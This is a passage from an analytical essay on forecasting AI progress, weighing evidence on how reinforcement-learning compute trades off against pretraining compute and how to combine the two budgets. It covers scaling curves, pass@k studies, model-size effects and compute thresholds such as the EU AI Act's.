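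The link between inference and pretraining is the weakest step in the argument, because one of the two estimates behind it comes from programs that play board games. If a hundredfold increase in inference compute improved capability as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the cube root would become a square root.

Even with such poor scaling, increasing RL compute was worthwhile while it was a small share of training compute. In Ord's example, a developer raises RL compute tenfold, from 1 to 10 percent of pretraining compute, and total training compute grows by only about 9 percent. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large, and each tenfold increase after that multiplies the total by nearly ten. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from scaling RL before it became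 too expensive.

### A shifted curve and a flatter one

Ord connects this slow improvement to the small amount of information in each reward. There is a mathematical objection to that explanation. Suppose reinforcement learning always needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same thing. If pretraining with C FLOP brings a gain of a × log₁₀ C, reinforcement learning with C FLOP brings

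a × log₁₀(C / 10,000) = a × log₁₀ C − 4a

The constant 4a lowers the whole curve without changing its slope, so each further tenfold increase in RL compute still adds as much capability as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The curve would be flatter only if the inefficiency grew during training.

Longer rollouts could have this effect. R1-Zero's rollouts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If length grows in proportion to steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times the steps, which halves the slope. This would explain a square root, but not the cube root that Ord's figures imply.

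Two other causes are easier to fix. A model that already solves nearly all its problems learns little from each new score, and a model that goes over the same problems many times may learn habits that don't help elsewhere. A developer can fix both by collecting more and harder problems. When RL compute was cheap, adding compute was easier than adding problems, but as compute gets more expensive, developers have more reason to pay for problems. The slope in OpenAI's early charts may therefore be lower than the slope developers get later.

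Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, questions his evidence, noting that he read his slopes off a handful of points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. This criticism is only partly fair, because Ord found a version of the o1 chart with relative numbers, which confirms the hundredfold range, but the absolute amounts are still unknown. The reply also points out that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost, and that better algorithms can make the curve much steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best training recipe had more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's algorithm, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

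The reply also disputes that longer answers will stay expensive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks tend to overstate the ability of small, cheap models. If the trend held, though, an answer that costs thirty times as much as a short one today would fall to the short one's current price in a year and a half to two years. That makes it more reasonable to credit RL compute with the gains from longer answers, but it doesn't reduce the RL compute needed to produce those gains.

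### Fitting a curve with a ceiling

Public experiments avoid the guesswork about axes. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, keeping back 1,000 of them as a test. Every 100 steps the model made 16 attempts at each test problem, and the researchers fitted the average pass rate R to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

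C is compute, measured in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises sharply and doesn't follow the curve.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" starts with runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours that each change one part of the method, then combines the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. To check that every part is useful, the paper removes one at a time and trains each resulting version for 16,000 GPU-hours, using the first half of the run to predict the second. Three identical runs gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so the paper treats differences under 0.02 as noise.

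Different recipes had different ceilings. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because it removed small mismatches between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them. Raising the rollout limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling, as did using larger batches. A recipe that looks better in a short run can therefore end up worse in a long one. With all the best choices in place, removing any one barely changed the ceiling and mostly made training slower.

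The main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours put the ceiling at 0.645, and the rest of the run followed it closely. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, did much worse. When fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74. Forecasts from the first half of a long run can therefore differ widely depending on the formula.

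On an S-shaped curve, the value of more RL compute eventually falls fast, approaching zero near the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues report a steepness exponent B of about 2 for their recipe. At that steepness, doubling compute from C_mid, the midpoint of the curve, takes a model from 50 to 80 percent of its total gain. Doubling it from four times C_mid takes the model only from 94 to 98.5 percent, which is about 1/28 as much gain per GPU-hour.

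This ceiling is for one recipe, one set of problems and one base model, so it is weak evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning in general. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. The researchers also didn't measure what more pretraining would have done, so the study alone can't show how much pretraining compute would give the same improvement as a given amount of RL compute.

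### How a developer divides the rollouts

The same number of rollouts can bring quite different gains. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 hours on H200 chips to study how best to divide them. They write the total as

C = problems per step × rollouts per problem × steps

They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For the main experiments, they sorted problems by how often one of these models already solved them. It solved the easy problems in 30 to 60 percent of attempts and the hard ones in at most about 6 percent.

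The model improved quickly and then levelled off with few rollouts per problem, but improved more slowly and for longer with many, so the best number of rollouts grew with the compute budget. On the easy problems, the best number grew to 512, and even 2,048 rollouts did no better. On the hard problems, it stopped growing earlier because many rollouts went to problems the model never solved, and the model did better with more training steps on the problems it sometimes solved.

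The researchers attribute the benefit of more rollouts to interference between problems. An update that helps the model with one problem can make it worse at another, and even on the easy set the model ended up almost never solving some problems it could solve before. More rollouts per problem made progress more even across problems. The best number of rollouts also depended on the number of problems. With 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, it peaked at 256, and with 512 the model overfitted and scored worse on new problems.

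A curve that flattens may therefore reflect how a developer used its compute. A developer that only adds training steps will reach a plateau sooner than one that also adds rollouts and problems, and a forecaster who measures the slope from the first developer's run will underestimate how much RL compute can improve a model. Cheng, Xie and colleagues count rollouts instead of FLOP but report similar conclusions when they count tokens.

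### Evidence from 2026

Newer studies haven't settled whether gains level off or keep growing with the logarithm of compute. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted both kinds of curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs. Both curves fitted almost perfectly and were often impossible to tell apart. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the logarithmic curve. The run on mathematics and programming levelled off, so the logarithmic curve increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were also more accurate on mathematics tests than on programming and planning tests.

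The only evidence for a frontier model is its developer's own account. Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite Meta's report that training scores for Muse Spark, released in April 2026, rose with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. This suggests that gains continue at larger scale, but improvement on training problems may not carry over to other tasks. If the rollouts also got longer, the gains would look smaller when plotted against compute.

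The closest thing to a measured exchange rate between pretraining and RL compute comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on records of human games and then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. They varied the compute for each stage, counted both in FLOP, and looked for the split that solved the most puzzles for a given total. At that split, moving a FLOP from one stage to the other makes no difference, so the exchange rate is one. An RL FLOP is worth more than a pretraining FLOP if RL has less than this share of the total, and worth less if RL has more.

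For a 20-million-parameter model, the share of total compute best spent on RL rose from 5 percent at small budgets to 32 percent at large ones. A formula fitted to all the runs puts the best share at about 20 percent for a 50-million-parameter model and 28 percent for a 680-million-parameter one. These figures count only puzzles solved on the first attempt. When Shen and colleagues instead gave the models 16 attempts and counted any success, RL hardly helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. By that measure, the exchange rate for the same runs is close to zero.

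### What happens to the rate as RL compute grows

Suppose a model's score rises by a points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute and by b points for every tenfold increase in RL compute. The gain from one more FLOP is then proportional to a/C_pre for pretraining and to b/C_RL for reinforcement learning. Dividing the second by the first gives

Exchange rate = (b / a) × (C_pre / C_RL)

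In Ord's figures, b/a is one third. The ratio is one half if RL compute follows a square root, and one if RL is inefficient by a constant factor but its curve is no flatter.

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | b/a = 1/3 | b/a = 1/2 | b/a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 167 | 250 | 500 |
| 1% | 33 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,000% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

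The size of the RL budget changes the rate by a factor of several thousand in every column, while the disagreement about slopes changes it by only a factor of three. Even if Ord's critics are right that reinforcement learning scales as well as pretraining, a rate measured when RL compute was 1 percent of pretraining compute would be a hundred times too high when the two are equal.

Suppose the hypothetical developer measured its rate when it had 100 units of pretraining compute and 1 unit of RL compute. With b/a at one third, the rate was 33. If it applied that rate to the next 49 units of RL compute, it would value them at about 1,600 units of pretraining compute. But raising RL compute from 1 to 50 units improves capability as much as multiplying pretraining compute by the cube root of 50, about 3.7, which adds about 270 units. The constant rate therefore overstates the value sixfold. Another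 50 units of RL compute would then be worth 26 more units of pretraining compute.

With b/a at one third, the rate reaches one when RL makes up a quarter of total compute. That share is within the range that Shen and colleagues found in chess, but the match may be a coincidence, since Ord's slopes come from a mathematics test and much larger models. The formula also implies that the best RL share is the same at every budget, while in chess it grew with the budget.

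Real exchange rates could fall faster than the table suggests once a run gets close to its ceiling, or more slowly if the developer keeps moving into new domains. A model trained with a lot of RL compute on mathematics may have had almost none on accounting, so the first rollouts there could bring large gains again. According to Epoch AI, much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into such new domains, and more reinforcement learning has let models do some tasks that they previously couldn't do however long they were allowed to think. An exchange rate exists for those tasks only if more pretraining could also have taught models to do them.

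## Test whether reinforcement learning can stand in for pretraining

An exchange rate between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) compute makes sense only if a developer can make up for less of one with more of the other. Counting them one for one assumes this works without limit. It gives a developer with 1 unit of pretraining compute and 149 of RL compute the same total as a developer with 100 and 50, though nobody would expect the two to produce the same model. How far RL can replace pretraining depends on what RL does to a model. If it only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do, pretraining limits what the model can do, and more RL compute can't raise that limit.

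### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts at a problem has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL adds abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

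With many attempts at each problem, RL-trained models usually solved fewer problems than their base models. The researchers compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions, and ran similar comparisons in programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

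They also tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained on 2,000 mathematics problems, testing it on 821 others from the same collection. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
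| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps raised the one-attempt score on new problems by 14.9 points, but the next 300 raised it by only 3.2. The score on the training problems kept rising, so much of the later compute apparently went into learning those particular problems.

With so many attempts, a model might hit the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the AIME problems that the models got right in under 5 percent of attempts. The base model had answered seven of these. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. The pattern was the same in programming, where luck is an unlikely explanation because a solution has to pass every test. On the full AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and an RL-trained version solved 19, all among those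 23.

Unequal numbers of attempts can also inflate published gains. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, point out that some reports give the RL-trained model many attempts and the base model few. When they retested published models under standard settings, two models' AIME scores differed from the reported scores by 7.9 and 6.1 points. They think this shows how sensitive the scores are to test settings, but they still consider RL effective.

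### Evidence that training adds abilities

Most of the opposing results come from longer training runs. ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, penalized the model for drifting from a reference copy and periodically reset the training. According to Tu and colleagues, the trained model found solutions that sampling from the base model did not, with the largest gains where the base model did worst. They add that RL often looks better on tests that count an answer only if the reasoning is also valid.

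Yue's run was shorter, and the researchers left open whether a model trained with more RL would eventually overtake the base model. The drift penalty alone can't explain the disagreement, because adding one to Yue's setup greatly lowered the score at 128 attempts.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found some of each effect in a model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its single-attempt score kept rising. They describe this as discovery followed by sharpening. They also raised the limit on answer length in stages from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so longer answers may account for part of the early rise.

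Researchers can study RL's effects more closely in chess because they can check every move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes strengthened correct moves that had been almost absent before, but it also reinforced wrong ones. This may be why their larger models improved when given one attempt but hardly at all when given 16.

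The difficulty of the problems matters too. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes experiments with synthetic problems, which let the researchers control the content of each training stage. RL increased the number of problems solved within 128 attempts only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were hard but within the model's reach. At equal compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 percent on hard problems unlike those in training.

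Some of the limit therefore seems to come from the difficulty of finding solutions during RL, and less from how much a model of a given size can learn. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, while a comparable model trained by RL did not. A model of that size could learn the additional abilities, but not through its own RL training in this case.

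### What reliability is worth

Sharpening is still valuable. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any of them fails. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the task 12 percent of the time, and one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes it 82 percent of the time. On a long task, a gain in reliability looks much like a new ability. Giving the weaker model 256 attempts at every step doesn't solve the problem unless something can pick out the right attempt, and most work has no known answers to check against.

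RL also had plenty of room left to improve single-attempt accuracy. After 450 steps, Yue's model solved 28 percent of new problems in one attempt, while the base model solved 69 percent when given 256 attempts. Even if 69 percent were a hard ceiling, RL compute could still produce large gains below it. The ceiling matters for a forecaster who wants to replace pretraining with RL on a large scale, because RL would then have to produce solutions that the base model never does.

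### Better base models learn more from RL

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured how a base model's size affects what it gets from RL. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on over 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. The failure rate L, the share of test problems a model got wrong, followed a power law in RL compute C:

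log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

N is the number of parameters and E sets the starting level. The exponent k is the learning efficiency, or how fast failures fall as compute grows. It rises with model size but levels off:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

For the base models, a fit to sizes up to 32 billion parameters gave K_max = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion, and predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's efficiency well. The rest of the table is derived from those two numbers.

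| Parameters | k | Fall in failures from ten times the RL compute | RL compute needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 1% | over 10⁷⁰ times as much |
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 10% | 8 million times |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 20% | 1,100 times |
| 72 billion | 0.122 | 25% | 290 times |
| Limit for very large models | 0.152 | 30% | 96 times |

The last column extrapolates the formula far beyond the experiments, but it shows how little RL can do for a weak base model. Larger models also get fewer training steps from the same compute, so at small budgets the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one. Tan and colleagues found the same kind of curve in Llama 3 models, but with a K_max of only 0.07 to 0.09, so size isn't the only property of the base model that matters.

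Ring-Zero also shows a large effect of size. The trillion-parameter model scored 89 percent on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, and one with 104 billion parameters scored 72 percent after 5,200. If answers were equally long, each step took roughly 8.5 times as much compute for the larger model, so it had used about six times as much RL compute in total. The larger model learned more per rollout, but the comparison doesn't show which learned more per FLOP.

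Model size and pretraining compute usually rise together, so these studies don't separate their effects. Shen and colleagues separated them by comparing chess models of the same size. Each tenfold increase in RL compute brought a larger gain in models that had been pretrained for longer. They found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Up to a point, then, more pretraining makes RL compute more valuable. The two partly complement each other, and simply adding their compute together doesn't account for this.

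### Depth without breadth

Ord guesses that sparse rewards limit the breadth of a model's skills more than their depth, which would limit how far RL compute can replace pretraining. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he points to DeepMind's game-playing programs. RL made them far better than people at Go and many Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and the Go program couldn't have beaten a child at tic-tac-toe. Pretraining, by contrast, uses text on thousands of subjects nobody had in mind, and developers discovered some of GPT-3's and GPT-4's abilities only after release. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL takes a larger share of training, and expects benchmark gains to be weaker evidence of untested skills.

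Tan and colleagues' models fit this description. RL on mathematics improved their scores on four other mathematics tests, from grade-school problems to the AIME. Their scores in programming and science barely changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. The science and logic tests had only 200 questions each, so a change of a few points could be due to chance, but a broad improvement would still have shown up.

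More recent results are mixed. In the 2026 experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, mathematics training helped one model and hurt the other on many tests in other subjects. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified theoretical model to predict that RL strengthens the skills a task requires and leaves the others largely unchanged.

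DeepSeek-R1 may be a partial exception. Tu and colleagues compared it with the version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to follow instructions, using factual questions, which are far from competition mathematics. R1 left 81 questions unanswered, while V3 left 480. On the questions both answered, R1 was correct 34.6 percent of the time and V3 27.5 percent. Two smaller reasoning models with RL training also left far fewer questions blank than the Qwen models they were compared with, but were no more accurate. R1's training went well beyond mathematics, so its gain may not be transfer from mathematics.

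None of these experiments tests training on hundreds of kinds of work at once, as the largest companies may now be doing. Ord's hypothesis allows for such training to succeed, since the developer would be spending compute on each skill separately. The evidence supports his hypothesis for narrow training, but it doesn't show how many domains a model must train on before RL starts to improve its performance in domains it hasn't practised.

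### A product instead of a sum

A simple model in which both kinds of compute matter is a product:

Capability = C_pre^a × C_RL^b

It is an illustration and hasn't been fitted to data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of two logarithmic gains, so the exchange rate is again (b/a) × (C_pre/C_RL). If a and b are equal, the rate is 100 when RL compute is 1 percent of pretraining compute, 1 when the budgets are equal, and 0.1 when RL compute is ten times as large.

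Suppose a developer keeps pretraining compute at 100 units and raises RL compute tenfold three times. If a and b are both 0.1, each tenfold increase raises capability by 26 percent.

| RL compute | Total compute | Increase in total | Gain in capability | Exchange rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 101 to 110 | 9% | 26% | 10 |
| 10 to 100 | 110 to 200 | 82% | 26% | 1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 200 to 1,100 | 450% | 26% | 0.1 |

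RL looks extraordinarily efficient in the first row and wasteful in the last, even though the method is the same and one formula describes both. The spectacular results of 2024 and early 2025 therefore don't conflict with Ord's pessimism about scaling RL further.

The product also limits how far one budget can replace the other. If the developer with 100 units of pretraining and 50 of RL compute had only 1 unit of pretraining, it would need 5,000 units of RL compute to reach the same capability with a and b equal. With b at a third of a, as in Ord's figures, it would need 50 million. If the two budgets were added instead, it would need only 149.

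The formula is wrong at the extremes. It gives a model with no RL a capability of zero, although pretrained models can do a great deal, and it makes the first FLOP of RL compute infinitely valuable. It also puts no ceiling on capability, unlike the curves Khatri and colleagues fitted to single recipes. The formula is useful for forecasting only where both compute budgets are substantial.

### Results that would refute it

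The cleanest test is to train many models with different splits of compute between pretraining and RL, then plot both budgets on logarithmic scales for the models that reach the same score. If the product is right, these models will lie on a straight line, because halving pretraining compute always requires the same multiple of RL compute to make up for it. If the line bends until no amount of RL compute can make up for a further cut in pretraining, the product overstates how far RL can replace pretraining, which is the error that matters most for a forecast.

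The best division of a budget is another test, and existing work already makes constant exponents doubtful. Under the product, the best RL share is b/(a + b) whatever the total budget, but in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments the best share grew with the budget. In Patel and colleagues' theoretical model, it can switch between rising and falling as the budget grows, and it also depends on how many errors the worked examples contain.

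A third problem is that RL brings larger gains on better base models. If capability is the inverse of the failure rate, b would be Tan and colleagues' k, which rises about thirtyfold between their smallest and largest models instead of staying constant. Another measure of capability might reduce this variation. One could also add a term c × log C_pre × log C_RL to the logarithm of capability, so that each budget makes the other more productive. With this term, if a is larger than b, the best RL share rises towards one half as the total budget grows. The chess results show a rise too, but one match in small models is weak evidence for an extra parameter.

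### A minimum of pretraining

RL can reward only what a model produces, so it becomes impractical when successes are too rare. A rollout of 10,000 tokens from a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, each success takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on average. If it succeeds once in 100 million attempts, each success takes about 7 × 10²² FLOP, more than ten times the token-count estimate of R1-Zero's entire RL compute.

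The chance of success falls quickly as the number of decisions that must be correct grows. In Patel and colleagues' model, an attempt earns a reward only if every decision in it is correct. A learner that guesses between two options gets six decisions right once in 64 attempts, and 20 right about once in a million. Imitating worked examples first shortens the early period when the learner rarely earns a reward, and the researchers confirmed this effect in a small language model on mathematical word problems.

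Yue and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both consider it impractical to train a language model from scratch with reinforcement learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered Go without learning from any human games, but a board game allows a limited number of moves, and self-play gives even a beginner plenty of wins. Language allows vastly more possible actions, most of which earn no reward.

Pretraining may also set a limit that better search can't overcome. In Patel and colleagues' model, the learner finds out during pretraining which features of the data to keep, and later stages can't recover any features it discards. The lowest possible error falls with the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so halving the error takes four times the data. Tang and colleagues similarly call pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" on what RL can reach, although they didn't vary the pretraining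 data to test this. Neither argument covers agents that can run experiments or look things up, which could in principle learn facts missing from their pretraining.

A pretraining minimum changes the exchange rate even for developers above it. Suppose capability depends on (C_pre − 80)^a × C_RL^b, so that only pretraining beyond 80 units counts and no amount of RL compute would help a developer below that level. With a and b equal, the developer with 100 units of pretraining compute and 50 units of RL compute would have an exchange rate of 20/50, or 0.4, compared with 2 if there were no minimum.

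A system that must do most kinds of work probably has a higher minimum than one that only has to do mathematics. If 50 units of RL compute are spread over 100 unrelated domains, each gets half a unit. Bringing every domain up to 50 units would take 5,000. The developer could instead make up the difference with pretraining, which improves all the domains together. That would take 100 times as much pretraining if a and b are equal, but only 4.6 times as much if b is a third of a. Starting from 100 units of pretraining, the developer would need about 360 more in the second case, compared with 4,950 more units of RL.

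Transfer between domains would reduce the amount of RL compute needed, and mid-training could lower the minimum. Nobody has measured the minimum for a system that broad, so 80 units is only a placeholder.

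## Choose a rule for adding the two budgets and see what it does to the date

A forecast with a single compute requirement needs a single figure for supply, so the forecaster has to combine pretraining and RL compute. The forecaster can count only pretraining and treat reasoning training as a software improvement, or add the two budgets. Another option is to convert RL compute into pretraining compute, either at a fixed rate or at a rate that falls as the RL budget grows. The forecaster can also fit capability directly to total compute.

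### Count pretraining only

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's actual compute. This ratio, called the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. For Anthropic's step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

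This rule leaves out the hypothetical developer's 50 units of RL compute, so the count stays at 100. The tenfold gain goes into the factor for better algorithms, which makes the developer's effective compute 1,000 units.

The advantage is that the forecaster doesn't need to know the RL budget, which developers rarely publish. Leaving that budget out also hardly changed the total at first. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models in its comparison probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than their base models.

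The tenfold figure is rough. In the Claude models, about half the gain on a logarithmic scale came from longer answers, which leaves roughly a threefold gain from the training itself. OpenAI's larger models also had better algorithms than its smaller ones, so part of the curve's apparent gain from compute came from algorithms. This makes extra pretraining look more effective than it is, which pushes the estimate down. The gain also varies by task, and about 10 percent of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

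The rule fails once RL budgets become large. If a developer holds pretraining at 100 units and raises RL compute from 50 units to 500, its models improve and its costs rise, but the count stays the same. The forecaster then has to attribute all the improvement to software progress, and may extrapolate it as if it cost nothing.

Suppose a forecaster measures a 250-fold gain in software efficiency over three years, or 6.3-fold a year, and that this includes a tenfold gain from the introduction of reasoning training. Without that step, the gain is 25-fold, or 2.9-fold a year. The higher rate will continue only if an advance as large as reasoning training arrives every three years.

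### Add the budgets

The plain sum is the most common rule. Epoch AI uses it in its database of models. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, used it too.

The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for the "cumulative amount of computation used for training". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it places extra duties on the model's developer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions, so RL compute would count in full.

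Even a small RL budget can put a model over a compute threshold if pretraining comes close to it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, so RL compute of just over 3 percent of that would put the model above the European limit. The formula isn't accurate to 3 percent, so nobody could tell from the published figures whether the model exceeds the limit.

Erben and colleagues argue for regulating by compute because a developer can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and it tracks how much money the developer has. They recommend using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability. But a forecaster needs a threshold that does track a fixed level, so the rule's success in law wouldn't show that it works for forecasting.

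For forecasters, a better argument for the sum is that Cotra's formula adds the two budgets in the same way, because her compute requirement already includes the extra compute needed to learn from sparse feedback. The sum therefore suits any forecast that uses her requirement.

The plain sum of the two budgets has already failed at least once as a measure of capability. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. A forecaster who compared the totals would therefore have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is more capable. Other algorithmic improvements may explain part of GPT-5's advantage, so this case doesn't show how much weight RL compute should get.

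### Convert RL compute at a fixed rate

A forecaster who wants to give RL compute more weight could derive a conversion rate from Epoch AI's tenfold gain. If RL compute was 20 percent of pretraining compute, each unit of RL compute was equivalent, on average, to 45 units of pretraining compute. Epoch AI published the gain but not this rate, and would probably object to anyone using the rate for later models.

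A fixed rate is simple and can be reasonable for a short forecast in which the RL share hardly changes. It also corrects the plain sum's obvious error for the first reasoning models, whose small RL budgets brought large gains.

But a fixed rate has absurd implications for how to divide a compute budget. At a rate of 45, the developer with 100 units of pretraining and 50 of RL compute has a total of 2,350. If it moved all but one unit of its pretraining compute into RL, its total would rise to about 6,700. To maximize its total, a developer would put everything into RL at any fixed rate above one and nothing into RL at any fixed rate below one. Developers do both pretraining and RL, which makes sense only if the rate falls as the RL budget grows.

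### Let the rate fall

The product formula for capability gives an exchange rate of (b/a) × (C_pre/C_RL), which falls as RL compute grows. Adding up the gain as the RL budget grows from a starting value C₀ gives a total in units of pretraining:

Total = C_pre × (C_RL / C₀)^(b/a)

If b/a is one third, as in Ord's figures, and RL compute starts at 1 unit, the developer's total is 100 × 50^(1/3), or about 370. A developer with about 370 units of pretraining compute and 1 unit of RL compute would have an equally capable model.

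This rule allows for large early gains and small later ones, and it doesn't imply that the developer should abandon pretraining. But it needs numbers that nobody has measured for frontier models. The total is about 710 if b/a is one half, and 5,000 if b/a is one. With b/a at one third, the total rises from 370 to about 790 if the count begins at 0.1 units of RL compute instead of 1. As the starting value approaches zero, the total grows without limit, so the rule can't be used to compare a reasoning model with a model that had no RL.

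A forecaster could check the rule by fitting b/a to one group of models and using it to predict another group with a different RL share. Consistently wrong predictions would mean that b/a isn't constant.

### Fit capability to total compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, avoid the conversion by relating METR's time horizon to the total compute that OpenAI uses for research and development. That total includes experiments and training runs, but not the compute for serving customers. They estimated OpenAI's spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars to FLOP.

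Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the factor for better algorithms. F can be any smooth function. The second equation makes algorithmic progress depend on E, the compute used for experiments, and lets new ideas become harder to find as A grows. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, the equations lead to a simple result:

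growth of time horizon = c × growth of total compute

Growth here means the rate of change of the logarithm. OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 to 2025, so c is constant too. If compute growth halves, time horizon growth also halves.

To test the link between training compute and time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly the same. After they allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation. This rose to 95 percent when they adjusted for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

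A forecaster can't use this test to decide how to count RL compute, because neither family includes models with the long reasoning training that began with o1. The only evidence that the relationship covers RL is the historical trend, most of which predates large RL budgets.

Still, the approach is practical because outsiders can estimate a company's spending much better than how it is split among pretraining, RL and experiments. Whitfill and colleagues also forecast the effect of a slowdown in compute. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they find that a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

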